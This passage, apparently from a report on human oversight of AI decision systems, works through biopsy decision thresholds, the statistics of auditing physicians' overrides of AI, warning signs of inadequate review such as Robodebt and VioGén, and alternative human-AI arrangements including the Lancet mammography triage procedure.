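If an unnecessary biopsy does 1 unit of harm and a missed cancer does 10, the physician's threshold for ordering a biopsy is a 9.1% risk of cancer. If the extra blame for missing a cancer counts as another 10 units to her, the threshold falls to 4.8%, and patients whose risk lies between the two figures will have biopsies that protect her more than them. If the AI instead recommends no biopsy and she would face 1 extra unit of blame for ordering an unnecessary one, her threshold rises from 9.1% to 16.7%, and some patients who need a biopsy won't get one.

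McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the system should sometimes withhold its recommendation when it is least certain. This discards some information but frees the reviewer to use her own. A hospital can also directly reduce the extra blame for overrides. It can judge an override on the evidence available at the time, and investigate a missed cancer the same way whether the physician overrode the AI or followed it.

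In their model, the reviewer weighs the evidence correctly, so any added deterrent to departing from the AI makes her decisions worse. But the recruiters Dell'Acqua studied overrode accurate systems too often, and a small deterrent might have helped them. Asking for a checkable reason is a better deterrent than blame, because it adds little work for someone who has a good reason but is hard to satisfy without one.

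### An audit of 40 overrides

Suppose a hospital follows up a physician's last 40 overrides, all on questions with two possible answers, and finds that she was right in 22, or 55%. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, her overrides help when she is right more than half the time. But the 95% interval, the range of long-run success rates reasonably compatible with her record, runs from roughly 40% to 70%, so the hospital can't tell from this record whether her overrides help or harm patients.

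If she is right in a share $p$ of $n$ overrides, the interval extends on each side of $p$ by about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If 55% of a physician's overrides have been correct, it takes about 400 overrides for the margin of error to fall below 5 percentage points and so rule out a true rate of 50%. Even then, a physician whose true rate is 55% would have only about an even chance of showing that she does better than 50%, because her results would vary by luck. Raising that chance to 80% takes nearly 800 overrides. If she reads 5,000 scans a year and overrides the AI on 2% of them, she will need four years to reach 400, and the hospital will probably have replaced the AI by then.

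The 40 cases can be enough to judge her overrides if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose again that a missed tumour is 10 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up. If she overrode the AI each time because she suspected a tumour it had missed, she needed to be right only 9% of the time to do more good than harm, and her record easily shows a benefit. If she dismissed tumours the AI had flagged, she needed to be right 91% of the time, and the same record shows serious harm. An audit should therefore count the two kinds of override separately.

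Sorting overrides by their reasons can also help. Suppose she relied on a documented fact in 18 of the 40 cases and was right in 16, and relied on her own reading in the other 22 and was right in 6. The intervals for her accuracy are about 67% to 97% in the first group and 13% to 48% in the second. If the harms are equal, the hospital has good evidence that she should keep acting on documented facts and stop acting on her reading alone. But it should choose the categories before it looks at the outcomes, because anyone who tries enough ways of dividing 40 cases will find a pattern by chance.

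The overrides don't show how many of the AI's mistakes the physician accepted. The hospital can estimate that number by following up a random sample of the findings she let stand. The EDPS recommends sampling that represents different groups of people, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain. It also warns that sampling usually finds a mistake only after the decision has taken effect.

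Auditors can get faster answers by planting test cases. Airport security systems insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable times and immediately tell the screener whether she caught them. A hospital could do the same with old scans whose diagnosis is certain, as long as no result enters a real patient's file. The hospital should include cases in which the AI is right but looks wrong, because otherwise physicians will score well by overriding the AI whenever it looks wrong.

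### Whether authority should depend on the record

The reason to limit a reviewer's authority is that her bad overrides harm patients. Judges differ in how well they override an algorithm, and physicians probably do too. If a physician's overrides clearly harm patients, her seniority does not justify letting her continue to override the AI.

But with small samples, a hospital can easily punish physicians for bad luck. Suppose 100 physicians each make 40 overrides, and each override has a 50% chance of being right. About 32 of the physicians will be right in 22 or more cases, and about 32 will be right in 18 or fewer. A hospital that gave authority to the first group and took it from the second would be acting on chance alone.

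The comparison can be unfair even with large samples. A physician who treats patients with rare conditions may face more difficult disagreements with the AI than her colleagues do. If a poor success rate could lose her the authority to override, she might override only when she is certain and let probable mistakes stand. The hospital could compare physicians on similar cases, but that would make each sample smaller.

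A sensible compromise is to use physicians' combined records to set the rules for everyone. Twenty physicians with 20 overrides each provide 400 cases, enough to learn whether a certain kind of reason for overriding tends to be good. One physician's record can prompt a conversation with her or a closer look at her cases. The hospital should restrict her authority only if the evidence is strong or she repeatedly skips the procedure, and only as far as the law on independent professional judgment allows.

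### Warning signs

Some signs that a procedure is failing appear long before the outcomes do. Each can also have an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no overrides | The AI is rarely wrong | Whether reviewers catch planted mistakes |
| Many approvals within a few minutes | The reviewer read the cases earlier | When she opened each file |
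| Reasons such as "I disagree" or "clinical judgment" | She was short of time | Whether she can name a fact when asked |
| A burst of overrides after a well-known AI mistake | The system has a new fault | Whether the recent overrides were right |

The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Without knowing how often the system was right, we can't tell from that rate whether the officers were reviewing its recommendations properly.

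Batch approvals can be a sign of inadequate review. Someone who approves 200 recommendations in an hour spends an average of 18 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a patient's file. The employer's targets may be the cause. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to people on welfare, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), many processed them without proper review because management rewarded volume over accuracy. Training those employees to be more sceptical would have achieved little while the targets remained.

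### Alternatives to one reviewer's veto

Debevoise & Plimpton, a law firm, argued in an article written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal that the human shouldn't automatically win every disagreement. It describes five arrangements:

| Arrangement | Example | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The AI ranks the options and a human chooses | Selecting applicants for interview | The final choice depends on many intangible factors |
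| The AI acts and a human can reverse it | Blocking a suspicious card payment | Delay is harmful and the decision is easy to undo |
| The AI prevails | Stopping a truck whose driver is asleep | The human may be impaired, and a human mistake would do much more harm |
| Either one can trigger an action | Sending a mole for biopsy | Missing a case is much worse than a false alarm |
| Each checks the other | Reading mammograms | Both kinds of mistake are costly |

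If either the doctor or the AI can order a biopsy, no one has to decide which of them is right. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 moles are cancerous, and that the doctor and the AI each detect 90% of cancers and wrongly flag 10% of harmless moles. Alone, the doctor misses 5 cancers and orders 95 unnecessary biopsies. If their errors are independent, the either-can-order rule misses about 0.5 cancers and leads to about 180 unnecessary biopsies. That is about 19 extra unnecessary biopsies for each extra cancer found, which may be worthwhile for moles. The choice is harder for breast tissue because, as Debevoise & Plimpton point out, a breast biopsy is more invasive, painful and costly. The rule will also find fewer extra cancers if the doctor and the AI tend to miss the same ones.

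For mammograms, the article describes a more selective procedure from a study in The Lancet. The AI sorts scans into confidently normal, confidently cancerous and uncertain. A radiologist who knows the AI's answer reviews the normal ones. Another radiologist reads the rest without knowing which ones the AI classed as cancerous. If this radiologist sees no cancer in a scan the AI confidently classed as cancerous, a warning prompts a second look, by the same person or someone else, before the AI can be overruled. According to Debevoise & Plimpton, the study indicates that this procedure can reduce both missed cancers and false alarms. The procedure is weakest for scans the AI calls normal, because the radiologist who checks them already knows the AI's conclusion.

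Another option is to limit how long any person or group controls the reviews. The EDPS discusses a proposal by Laux for "institutionalised distrust", which assumes that reviewers can also be biased or mistaken. Organisations would have to justify using the system, rotate the people who supervise it, involve several people in decisions and publish tests of whether the oversight works. Rotation could stop a reviewer from growing too close to the system's supplier, but it would replace experienced reviewers with people who are still learning where the system fails.

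The biggest departure from an individual veto is to decide in advance which cases go to the AI and which to a human. In an earlier version of their paper (2023), Agarwal and colleagues found that, unless radiologists could correct their mistakes in using AI predictions, the best arrangement gave most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. The car-parts retailer could divide new and old parts this way. Where the law permits, a hospital might let the AI handle routine scans and send patients with metal implants to a radiologist. Staff would still need a way to report a relevant fact the AI lacks, so that the patient can be moved from the AI's list to the radiologist's.
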